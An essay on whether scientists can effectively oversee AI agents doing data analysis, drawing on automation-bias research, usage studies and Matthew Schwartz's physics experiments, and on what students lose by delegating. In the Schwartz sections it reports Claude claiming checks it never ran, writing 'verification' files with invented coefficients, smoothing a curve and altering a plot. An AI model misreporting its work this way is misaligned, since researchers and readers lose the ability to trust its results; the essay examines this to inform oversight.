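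A scientist can leave most faults uncorrected even when each of the four conditions usually holds. If each condition held for 80 per cent of faults, independently of the others, the scientist would correct only 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of them. The real figure could be higher, because several conditions may fail for the same faults. For example, a scientist who is short of time also opens fewer logs.

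### What an approval button provides

A permission card in Claude Science covers access to files and computers, so it doesn't show the scientist the choices in the script that matter. The scientist can click "allow" in about a second without reading the script or knowing any statistics. Refusing stops the job but leaves any faulty choice in the script, and the scientist has to find it before the next attempt.

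A written plan comes closer to meeting the conditions. It can include the statistical test, and the scientist can ask for a different one before the run. It can't list the choices the system will make later in response to the data, such as dropping a donor with odd measurements. The saved code and log contain those choices, but the scientist has to find the one that matters among hundreds of routine lines, after the figure is finished.

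More approval requests wouldn't necessarily improve oversight. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may stop reading them.

### Why people miss errors in reliable systems

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) reviews their experiments. It describes complacency as checking an automated process too rarely to notice when it goes wrong, and automation bias as following a machine's wrong recommendation or failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

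All of these could happen in the liver analysis. A complacent researcher might never open the log. A researcher with automation bias might copy an incorrect list of genes into a paper because the system labelled them significant, or assume that the statistical test was suitable because the reviewer agent didn't flag it.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias mainly by attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the others compete with monitoring. In the experiments they reviewed, both experts and beginners became complacent, and simple practice didn't prevent it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias either. Most of this research involved simulated controls or decision aids, where people had seconds or minutes to react. Scientists can reread an analysis a week later, so the results suggest which way they are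 likely to err but not how often.

Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. A person who has checked 30 sound analyses in a row expects the next to be sound and has had little practice at recognising a fault. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured how rarity affects a simpler task, looking for tools in cluttered pictures (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

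A more reliable system can therefore leave more errors undetected. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 analyses a year, of which four (20 per cent) contain a serious fault. If its members catch 80 per cent of the faults, an average of 0.8 a year go undetected. The laboratory then adopts an orchestrating system and runs 200 analyses a year, of which ten (5 per cent) contain a serious fault. If its members now catch half of the faults, five a year go undetected.

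These numbers are invented, but they show why people can disagree about whether such a system makes research more reliable. The share of analyses with an undetected fault falls from 4 to 2.5 per cent, so a result picked at random is less likely to be wrong. But the laboratory now produces about six times as many wrong results, and each could mislead another group. To keep the number of wrong results at 0.8, its members would have to catch 92 per cent of the faults. At two hours per check, they would need 400 hours to check 200 analyses, compared with 40 hours for 20. If the laboratory can't spare more than the original 40 hours, each analysis gets 12 minutes.

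### How often scientists question the output

Liao and colleagues released OpenAI's study of 1,819 scientists in November 2026. The scientists came from a programme that, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, offers 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free access to OpenAI's most advanced models.

The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, and more often on those that needed expertise. This could mean that they supervise hard tasks more closely. It could also mean that the model makes more obvious mistakes on hard tasks, or that the scientists understand less of the answer and ask for an explanation. Closer supervision would be reassuring, but needing an explanation would suggest that they lack the knowledge to judge the answer.

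A follow-up checks an answer only if it brings in something that could show the answer to be wrong. A scientist who types "are you sure?" gets more output from the same model, which may repeat its mistake or abandon a correct answer because the user seems to doubt it.

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas* reports that about 45 per cent said the model was less useful because they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. With that many respondents, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The other 55 per cent are harder to interpret, because some may have found few errors or checked quickly, while others may not have checked at all.

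*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), citing a report in Nature, describes outside researchers' criticisms of the study. OpenAI used software to classify the messages without anyone reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could check the labels by hand. The participants already wanted to use AI, so they may trust its answers more than other scientists do, or they may know its weaknesses better and check more. It isn't clear which way this skews the results. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

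Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the survey's figures on productivity. Respondents estimated that without AI, coding for research would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. Glynn said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse, which fits what METR found in its trial with programmers. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that Zhicheng Lin, who studies research methods at Yonsei University in South Korea, was surprised that scientists used ChatGPT mostly to work faster and develop ideas, and less to make their results more accurate.

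In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in office and other knowledge-based jobs about whether they think critically about an AI's output. The participants described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Participants also said they put less effort into producing material and more into verifying it and fitting it into their work.

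The survey's result is consistent with automation bias, but it can't show that trusting the AI made anyone think less. People may have trusted it most on easy tasks that needed little thought anyway. The study also relies on self-reports, and people can't report mistakes they didn't notice. Few of the respondents' tasks resembled a scientific analysis. If the result does apply to scientists, those who use an orchestrating system to work outside their field may question it least because they have the least confidence in their own judgement, even though they have the most to check.

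### Does expertise help people direct an agent?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has much more data on this question, although most of it concerns programming. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Scientists were among the five largest occupational groups the researchers could identify.

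The researchers had a language model list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who made them. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry it out, such as what code to write. This division of labour may be sensible in software, but in data analysis the code often contains decisions that affect the conclusion. In the liver study, for example, a single filtering threshold in a script could determine whether the neutrophils stay in the dataset.

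The model also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to apply.

Users with more expertise succeeded more often. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains solid evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33 per cent. The difference was proportionally larger when something went wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, 4 per cent of novices and 15 per cent of experts still achieved a verified success. Novices gave up without writing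 any code in 19 per cent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Working in software made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, software workers achieved a verified success in 34 per cent and other people in 29 per cent.

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, which is encouraging for a biologist who knows some statistics but isn't a statistician. However, success here means that users achieved what they set out to do. If a researcher asks for a list of genes that differ between children and adults and thanks Claude for it, the session may count as a success even if most of the genes are false positives, because only someone who recognised the mistake would mark it as a failure. The study could therefore underestimate how much deep expertise adds, since experts are the most likely to notice that a finished-looking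 result is wrong.

The two ratings may also measure partly the same thing. A user who asks Claude to write and run tests is more likely to get a high expertise rating, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, but this wouldn't remove the overlap. They acknowledge that they couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards, and that every classification depends on a model's reading of the transcript. They also left out sessions that ran without a user taking part, where oversight is likely to be weakest.

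Expertise also makes supervision harder because experts get more output from each instruction. In a typical expert session, each instruction led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from Claude, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. At 250 words a minute, the expert would need about 13 minutes to read what one instruction produced. Part of this gap reflects differences in the work. When the researchers controlled for the type of task and several other factors, output rose by 13 per cent with each level of expertise, or about 1.6 times as much for an expert as for a novice.

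People also use AI for tasks they don't know well. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, found that 43.5 per cent of messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. The sample wasn't limited to scientists, but a biologist who asks for statistical code is doing the same thing. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* quotes the report's warning that specialists "remain critical for expert-level judgment and review".

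### A physicist who checked every step

In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard University, describes in unusual detail how he supervised an AI system. In December 2025 he had Claude Opus 4.5 write a theoretical physics paper. He could give it only text instructions, and he couldn't edit the files or paste in his own calculations. He chose a problem that he would normally give to a second-year graduate student and was confident he could solve himself.

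When electrons collide with their antiparticles, positrons, they produce a spray of particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the spray's shape. Physicists' usual approximations for how often each value occurs fail at one point, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Claude worked through a plan with 102 tasks. Its first pass took about two and a half hours, and after three days it had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Schwartz initially thought the draft looked professional, but he changed his mind when he read it carefully.

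| What Claude did | What someone needed to notice it |
|---|---|
| Went on to the next stage after 7 of 14 tasks | A look at the plan |
| Dropped one of the three standard sources of uncertainty and smoothed the curve | Knowledge of how physicists build an uncertainty band |
| Took the paper's central formula from a different physical system without adapting it | Specialist knowledge and hours of work |
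| Wrote "verification" documents containing invented coefficients | A comparison with the formulas in the paper |
| Left in a stray log(4π) | Knowledge of the field's convention for removing infinite terms |

A careful person without physics training could have found some of these errors, but the wrong formula, which the rest of the paper depended on, was harder to catch. Even Schwartz missed it at first because it looked natural. He needed hours to confirm that it was wrong, but then only a short instruction to have Claude derive the missing part from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

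Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check the calculations. This helped, and GPT solved one integral that Claude had been unable to solve. But in a few cases all three models missed the same terms, including the log(4π).

The time Schwartz spent checking depended heavily on what he knew. Claude couldn't identify which checks to run, so he had to name the standard ones in his field, and each revealed further mistakes. Claude did each check in about five minutes, while a student who had never done them might have needed two weeks for each. But a supervisor who didn't know the checks existed couldn't have asked for them, and Claude often reported that it had verified something when it hadn't.

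The project took two weeks. According to *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*, a commentary on his account, Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours on it. He estimates he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. The speedup over working alone is therefore between 6.5 and 11 times, close to the tenfold figure he quotes. His estimate is more convincing than many others because it includes the time spent checking, although the time without AI is still a guess. It also applies to an expert who picked a problem he could already solve.

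Schwartz nearly missed the most serious error even though he met all four conditions for effective oversight. He could see Claude's notes on each task, had written a textbook on the subject, set aside the time, and could demand a new calculation.

Schwartz has since changed how he works. By the time he wrote his account, he usually had four or five projects running at once and moved between windows to check the output and send new instructions. He compares this to a chess champion playing five grandmasters. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when attention is divided in this way. Schwartz is probably better than most people at spotting a wrong formula, but their review gives no reason to think that expertise would protect him from complacency.

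In a second account, *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped trying to make Claude work like a student and let it look for problems that suit its abilities. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations occur in many fields, so Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and elsewhere. At first the results were often correct but of little scientific interest, and he worked with specialists to find better questions. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, an ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug" and then helped him turn it into a better model.

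NDTV Profit reports that this work produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. If each had needed the 50 to 60 hours that Schwartz spent on the first paper, he would have had to work 138 to 166 of the 168 hours in a week, so he can't have supervised them all in the same way. They may have needed less of his time partly because exact calculations are easier to check. Anyone can compare an exact formula for an integral with a numerical estimate, but no test that quick would have exposed the wrong formula in his first paper. The specialists presumably also did some of the checking.

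Schwartz says that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with it in unfamiliar ones. He once caught Claude altering a plot, so he knows how it can go wrong, but he still can't recognise a doubtful claim about tree growth as a forest ecologist would. The specialists can supply that knowledge, but only for the claims they look at. His advice to other researchers includes inspecting the charts directly, according to NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* In the first project, this would have been necessary but not enough, because the false plot, with its smoothed curve, looked similar to the correct one in the final paper.

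### Illusions of understanding

Schwartz noticed that he was agreeing too easily, but other scientists may not notice when they do the same. They may believe they have understood an analysis when they have only read its output. Anthropologist Lisa Messeri of Yale University and psychologist M. J. Crockett of Princeton University argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools encourage this mistake.

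Nobody can know everything a research project requires, so scientists rely on other people's knowledge. A biologist trusts a statistician about the statistics, and the statistician trusts the biologist about the cells. This works well if people know who deserves their trust. Increasingly, they also trust AI. Experiments suggest that people do so most readily when a task seems objective, requires careful reasoning, is difficult, or comes on top of a heavy workload, which are conditions common in scientific analysis.

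One of the three illusions that Messeri and Crockett say can follow is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something more deeply than they do. A researcher who has read Claude's clear explanation of why some genes differ between children and adults may feel able to defend it until a colleague asks what the result would have been without one of the donors.

In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that AI tools can help with. Schwartz's search for "Claude-shaped" problems carries this risk, although he made the choice openly and brought in specialists to counteract it. OpenAI found that more than two-thirds of the scientists in its study used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, has a related fear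 that this could concentrate research on the same popular topics, and UA.News reports that the study also raises this concern.

An AI tool's output reflects its training data and its developers' decisions. For example, a tool might present the cell-by-cell test as the neutral default because many published studies used it. The belief that a tool has no point of view, or can represent all points of view, is called the illusion of objectivity.

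Messeri and Crockett argue that better models would not remove these illusions of understanding, and might strengthen them by seeming more like trustworthy colleagues. They fear a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less", because the illusions can arise even when the system makes no mistakes. For example, a scientist can publish a correct result without knowing when it would stop being correct, and then apply it where it doesn't hold.

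The argument comes from an analysis of how scientists write about AI, combined with earlier psychological research, and includes no measurements of scientists using orchestrating systems. Scientists also used statistical software without understanding its algorithms long before language models, and science has continued to advance. The difference may be one of degree. Users of statistics programs still had to choose the test, even if they couldn't have written its code, whereas an orchestrating system can also choose the test.

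Schwartz says that he is learning more than ever and no longer gets stuck. He may well be right, because he can connect new results to decades of knowledge. But people under an illusion of understanding would say the same. Asking them to explain a result, or to predict what a change to the analysis would do, without the system's help would show the difference.

### Who answers for the errors

Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author of his physics paper. The preprint server arXiv doesn't allow this, on the grounds that a language model can't take responsibility, and Schwartz accepts the argument. He states in the acknowledgements that Claude performed all the calculations and that he is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity".

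That simple rule discourages scientists from publishing careless work and blaming the software. ArXiv has also clarified that authors face a one-year ban if their papers show clear signs of unchecked model output or invented references, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. But such a penalty works best against obvious careless mistakes, such as invented references, which are easy to prove. Readers of Schwartz's first draft could not have proved from the wrong formula alone that he hadn't checked it, because he had looked at it and missed the error.

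Some philosophers think the rule can also be unfair. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and users can't fully predict or control what they do, and it seems wrong to blame people for what they can't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem, in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A doctoral student who has to approve 200 analyses a year at 12 minutes each would be in a similar position.

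Defenders of the rule can answer that science has always assigned responsibility to people who didn't do the work. Schwartz points out that graduate students put their names to papers they can't fully understand, and that everyone blames the professor when something is wrong. The professor chose the student, set the task and decided to publish, and a scientist who delegates an analysis to an AI system makes the same choices. An important difference is that a student can explain what he or she did, suffers if the work turns out to be false, and usually learns from it, whereas a scientist who uses an AI system bears all of the consequences.

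Peer reviewers could do some of the checking, but they don't always catch the error either. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a blog post, describes an article in the journal Physics Letters B that the physicist Steve Hsu based on an idea from GPT-5. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, concluded after publication that the idea was wrong. One disputed article doesn't show how often this happens. In OpenAI's study, more than a quarter of the scientists had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid. If authors and reviewers rely on similar models, they could miss the same errors.

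The four conditions for effective oversight can help divide the responsibility. If a product hides a choice that changes the result, its maker should bear part of the blame, and so should a laboratory head who demands more analyses than anyone has time to check. The scientist is still responsible for deciding to publish. A biologist who can't judge a statistical test may not be at fault for missing that it was unsuitable, but she is at fault if she publishes the result without asking someone who can judge it.

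## Which skills doing analysis forms

Matthew Schwartz could correct Claude's physics because he had spent decades doing similar calculations. A student starting a doctorate today can have an agent do them from the first week. What that student loses depends on which skills people learn by doing analysis. There may be at least four: operating the software, choosing a method, noticing that a result looks wrong, and deciding which questions are worth asking. Routine analysis teaches some of these much better than others.

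### Four abilities

To operate software, scientists need to know the commands, file formats and settings that make a program run. They usually learn these during routine analysis, from manuals, repetition and error messages. An orchestrating system can do nearly all of this work, but fixing errors sometimes also teaches a student about the data. In the liver study, a script might fail because one child appears under two identification numbers. A student who traces the error learns that the dataset contains fewer children than it seems to, but may never find this out if an agent repairs the file.

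To choose a method, a scientist has to know which test suits which data. Courses teach the rules, such as the need for independent observations, but recognising which rule applies to a new problem is harder. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment in which people learned formulas for the volumes of different solids. Some practised one type of solid at a time, and others practised the types in mixed order. A week later, the mixed group solved 63 per cent of new problems and the other group 20 per cent. One explanation is that mixing makes people notice how the problems differ.

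Routine analysis often resembles practising one type of problem at a time. A student who runs the laboratory's usual cell-by-cell test on ten datasets becomes quick at running it but never has to ask whether it is suitable. Routine work is therefore a common but not very good way to learn to judge whether a test suits the data.

Noticing that a result looks wrong is harder to teach from a book. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that we have tacit knowledge, "things that we know but cannot tell", such as how we keep our balance on a bicycle. Medical students can read a list of symptoms, but Polanyi thought that they learn to recognise a disease only by practising on patients under a teacher's guidance. A researcher who glances at a plot and senses that the scale is off may have learned to do so in a similar way. Researchers usually get this practice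 from routine analysis, because it supplies many cases and they often find out later whether a suspicion was right. Some of this ability is easy to put into words, however. For example, anyone who knows that a meal can't raise body temperature by 15°C can explain what is wrong with Biomni's result.

Scientists learn which questions are worth asking mostly from other scientists and from disappointing projects. Polanyi recalls in his memoir, *My Time with X-rays and Crystals*, that the chemist Fritz Haber criticised him for taking on a problem that was too large and not yet ripe. The director of his new institute then gave him "a piece of meat to cook", a pattern of dots produced by X-rays passing through plant fibres. Working on data can show a student which questions the data could answer, but not which answers other scientists would care about. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that an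 important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to individuals, according to Taber's (2013) review of one of his books. If so, a student needs to spend time with that community, whether the student or an AI system runs the analysis.

### Copying a laser

Collins had earlier studied a case in which missing knowledge was easy to detect. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to build their own, and also interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone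 who had all the details but had never built the laser.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one detail that the circuit diagrams did not convey. Builders naturally put the laser's large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

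Experienced builders didn't always know what mattered either. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that followed this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. Another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

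*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a later study of physicists measuring sapphire crystals, lists several reasons why such knowledge isn't passed on. People sometimes hide it, or the expert doesn't realise that a detail needs explaining and the learner doesn't know what to ask. An agent's log deals with concealment fairly well, because it contains the commands the agent ran. It helps less with the second problem, because a student may not know which commands to ask about. The log also can't record information the agent never had, such as how a technician handled the samples.

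The laser study is limited as evidence about data analysis because, as Collins acknowledges, a new experimental device is an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. Another laboratory can run the code for an analysis without visiting anyone, so the study is better evidence about judging an analysis than about repeating one. Missing knowledge can also be harder to notice in analysis. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so builders who lacked some essential knowledge soon found out, whereas a scientist with the wrong list of genes may get no such warning.

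### Performance and learning

A supervisor can observe how well a student performs but has to infer what the student has learned. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as what lasts or carries over to new situations, and performance as what people do during training.

Good performance in training can be a misleading sign of learning. In an experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, people practised three sequences of rapid movements, either one sequence at a time or in random order. Those who practised one at a time improved faster. Ten days later, in a test that mixed the sequences, they seemed to have learned almost nothing, while the other group did far better.

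The Bjorks call these obstacles "desirable difficulties", because they slow people down during practice but help them remember. Having to produce an answer instead of reading it is another such difficulty. People who look up something they could have worked out lose an opportunity to learn, and they may not notice. In a study of painting styles, most participants learned better when the researchers mixed different artists' works, but most believed that seeing one artist at a time had helped them more.

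Difficulty helps learners only if they know enough to overcome it, so a student who knows no statistics may gain nothing from a week of failed attempts to fit a model. The Bjorks also argue that people learn little from repeating something they can already recall easily. By that reasoning, a student learns very little from the fiftieth routine quality check in a row.

Most of the experiments involved short tasks, with tests a few days later. The results make it plausible that delegation reduces learning, but we can't estimate from them how much learning a doctoral student loses by delegating a year of work.

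### Alice and Bob

The cosmologist Minas Karamanis uses a thought experiment to explore which skills people form by doing analysis in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026). A new professor of astrophysics gives two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, projects that the professor could finish in a month or two but expects to take each student about a year. Alice has to build software that measures a statistical pattern in how galaxies cluster, and Bob's project is similar.

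Two students, Alice and Bob, each publish a sound paper after minor revisions, and in weekly meetings their professor can't tell their progress apart. Alice reads the papers with a pencil, gets stuck, and slowly works out how everything fits together. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, explain the methods, fix the code and write the article. By the end, Alice can write the central calculation from scratch and see from a plot that something is wrong. Without the agent, Bob is no more capable than a first-year student who hasn't started yet.

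The argument rests on three premises:

- Bob learns much less than Alice, although their papers are equally good.
- Scientists need what Bob missed in order to choose problems, recognise wrong results and supervise others.
- Nobody can learn it without going through the slow work.

If all three are true, Bob's paper may help him get a job that he can't do properly. Karamanis adds that Bob is responding rationally to pressure to publish, and that a department that needs papers has little reason to stop him.

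The essay also uses a different argument from the astrophysicist David Hogg, who thinks that training people is part of the purpose of astrophysics. Nobody's life depends on the exact age of the universe, so a result loses much of its value if no scientist was trained in producing it. This argument could justify Alice's year even if agents never made mistakes. It is much less persuasive for Alzheimer's drug research, because patients benefit from a drug whoever finds it.

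### Does Bob learn less?

Karamanis stipulates that Bob learns nothing, so the thought experiment can't show it. In practice, Bob would probably learn something from a year of meetings and explanations. If he can discuss his project as well as Alice can, a few unexpected questions would show whether he understands part of it or is repeating what the agent told him.

It is much more plausible that Bob learns less than Alice, because she has to produce answers while he mostly reads them. She also gets more practice at finding her own mistakes. When her script draws a nonsensical plot, she has to work out why, whereas Bob's agent may fix the fault before he has thought about it. Trials that test people after they have worked with AI can measure this difference more directly.

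Christopher Cotton, an economist at Queen's University in Canada, reports seeing students like Bob. He told Morantz (2026), in *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good*, that students increasingly present complex analyses with confidence but without a reasonable understanding of them, and that the work often looks right on the surface but has serious problems of method. This is one teacher's impression, and it doesn't show what the same students would have learned without AI.

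### Does Bob need what he missed?

Bob probably doesn't need much of the first ability, operating software. Karamanis sees no harm in asking an AI for a forgotten plotting command. Similarly, Noble (2026) argues in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that scientists who use AI models in their research don't necessarily need to be able to program one from scratch, but do need to understand how people design and test these models, and to challenge their output.

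The ability to notice a wrong result is harder for researchers to do without than some other skills. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) describes how Cecilia Garraffo, an astrophysicist at the Center for Astrophysics | Harvard & Smithsonian, asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Claude produced an impressive-looking paper, but when Garraffo read it, she realised that it only restated existing ideas in a complicated way. A researcher who hadn't learned to spot such problems might have submitted it.

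In response to the common argument that better models will soon stop making such mistakes, Karamanis predicts that they will let agents tackle a wider range of problems, but that someone will still have to know what the answer should look like. This prediction applies better to a claim about children's livers than to a proof that a computer has verified. How much people need the knowledge Bob lacks therefore depends on how else they can check the result, as well as on how good the agent is.

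Bob could also rely on colleagues. Noble doubts that every scientist needs the full mix of skills, and suggests teams of computer scientists, data managers and subject specialists. This would work for Bob as long as he knows when to ask for help and someone on the team, trained differently from him, can judge the analysis.

### Could he learn it faster?

Karamanis says there is no shortcut, partly because nobody knows in advance which afternoon of debugging will prove important years later. But some of those afternoons may be unnecessary. A student who spends two weeks chasing a factor-of-two error learns to check sign conventions, but a good teacher might have taught the same lesson in a day.

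People can also learn to judge things that they can't make. In the study of painting styles, participants saw six paintings by each of 12 artists and then had to identify who had painted new ones, without doing any painting themselves. A student could similarly study 100 short analyses, some sound and some faulty, and try to find the faults before seeing the answers. At an hour each, this would take two and a half working weeks and might include more kinds of error than Alice meets in a year.

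This exercise doesn't work without the answers. Bob also sees many analyses, but nobody tells him when he accepts a wrong one.

Working beside an expert can help too, as a study of sapphire measurements shows. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals vibrate for an unusually long time after being struck, but Western laboratories couldn't reproduce the measurements. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week with them. Working alone, the Glasgow team tried 20 ways of suspending a crystal over three weeks and still failed. The physicist returned in 1999, and after another week together they obtained the first comparable result in the West.

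The earlier crystal had turned out to be poorer than the expert had thought, and he brought another one, so his presence wasn't the only difference. But the Glasgow team retained what it had learned, and one of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford University with no Russian colleague present, on a crystal grown in the United States.

The third premise is therefore too strong. Bob could probably learn faster than Alice did, but he would still have to make his own attempts and find out where they went wrong.

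### The case for handing over routine work

Karamanis hardly considers what else Alice could do with her year. If an agent can do the project in days, she could spend most of the year on questions nobody has answered. Garraffo's group set out to remove the technical barriers of mathematics and computing while keeping the part of physics she considers enjoyable, which is refining the questions. She told Sokol that it is "very narcissistic, in a way" to hide the truth so that people can feel they discovered it.

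Much routine work also teaches little. Converting file formats and waiting for jobs to finish take up hours that a student could spend comparing methods or talking to other scientists. Even Alice, who does all her own work, gets little practice at deciding which questions are worth asking, because the professor chose hers.

Agents can also explain their steps. A student can ask at midnight why people rather than cells are the independent observations, and ask again if the answer doesn't make sense. Few supervisors have time for that. Cotton himself uses AI as a "sparring partner" for new ideas and thinks it can be an excellent tutor if users take the time to absorb the material. Polanyi made a similar point about human teachers, whose explanations succeed only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out. Bob can get the same explanations as a more careful student, but he doesn't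 need to understand them to get his paper.

Many scientists who use an agent would not otherwise have spent a year learning to program. The astronomer Alyssa Goodman and her group had tried for years to isolate the motion of a galaxy's spiral arms from other patterns in their data. ChatGPT solved the problem in a few minutes, and the group now plans several papers from the results. A biologist who would never have learned to write code loses no programming skill by delegating it, but if she would otherwise have worked with a statistician, she loses the statistician's judgement.

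### What earlier tools show

Supporters of delegation can also point out that scientists have handed over manual work many times without losing their expertise. The table compares four cases.

| Earlier change | Work it took over | What the scientist still did | How a fault could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human "computers" studying photographs of the sky | Marking and measuring galaxies, calculating | Chose questions and interpreted results | Someone else re-examined the photograph |
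| Statistical packages | Arithmetic | Chose the test | Someone knew the test's assumptions |
| Automated crystallography | Much of the measuring, calculating and model-building | Prepared samples and interpreted structures | The structure didn't match the measured pattern |
| Ready-made lasers | Building the device | Designed experiments that used the beam | The laser produced no beam |

The astronomer Vera Rubin built on work that she hadn't done herself. Harvard employed women as "computers" to study its photographic plates, and one of them, Muriel Mussells Seyfert, marked 431 galaxies at the centre of the Coma Cluster on a plate from 1934. Her work helped to estimate the cluster's mass, and the estimate supported the idea that the cluster contained unseen matter. Rubin came across the data in the early 1950s, and later found firmer evidence for dark matter without having counted those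 galaxies. When an agent does such counting, perhaps nobody gains the experience that Seyfert did.

Statistical packages didn't end expertise in statistics, but researchers can use them without being able to judge whether a method suits their data. Most of the 205 gene-activity studies that Squair and colleagues examined used unsuitable methods, even though specialists knew better ones.

Crystallography gives stronger support to delegation. Crystallographers shine X-rays through a crystal and work out the arrangement of its atoms from the resulting pattern of spots. Software now does much of the work that people once did by hand. Scientists can check a proposed structure without repeating that work, by calculating the pattern it should produce and comparing it with the measurements, including some that the software didn't use to build the structure. A researcher with a list of genes from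 six donors has no comparable way to test the list against the data already collected. Crystallography's continued success shows that the field can produce good structures without everyone doing the calculations by hand, but not that today's users understand the method as well as their predecessors did.

Within a few years, Canadian firms were selling the TEA laser, and buyers no longer needed to know where to put the capacitor. Collins describes such "turnkey" packaging as one way a difficult procedure becomes routine. Packaging can make a skill unnecessary for most users, as long as the manufacturer keeps the knowledge and users can tell when the device has failed. An AI system that runs research tools may be easy to buy and use, but it can return a convincing figure even when the analysis behind it is wrong.

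These cases suggest that scientists can safely stop learning a manual skill when faults are obvious or an independent check exists. Operating software often meets that condition, because a program that won't run produces an error message, but choosing a statistical test usually doesn't.

### Performing with the system and judging without it

Karamanis says that if every AI company went bankrupt tomorrow, his experienced colleagues would be slower but not lost. The ability to work without AI matters even if the system is always available, because scientists need independent judgement whenever it makes a mistake.

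Papers are a poor way to detect that judgement. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 analyses right. Bob accepts them all. Alice, after her training, uses the same agent and corrects seven of the ten mistakes, so 97 of her analyses are right. If each of them publishes one analysis a year, the chance that Alice corrects even one mistake in five years is

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30.

Even a hiring committee that could identify every error would therefore see no difference in 70 per cent of cases. If the agent got 99 of 100 right and Alice still caught 70 per cent of its mistakes, the chance of seeing a difference would fall from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate both sides of the argument. As agents improve, Alice's training becomes less valuable for each paper, but it also becomes harder to notice when a scientist lacks that training.

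We would learn more by testing people without the system, provided that the test measures whether they can recognise a faulty analysis. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of Garraffo's group, told Sokol that he is in a "sweet spot" because he learned to code and supervise students before AI arrived. He can use Claude without trusting it blindly. If he forgot how to write a plotting script, he might do badly on a programming test but still recognise a faulty analysis. After a few weeks of practice, Bob might pass the programming test and still not see what is wrong with the cell-by-cell test.

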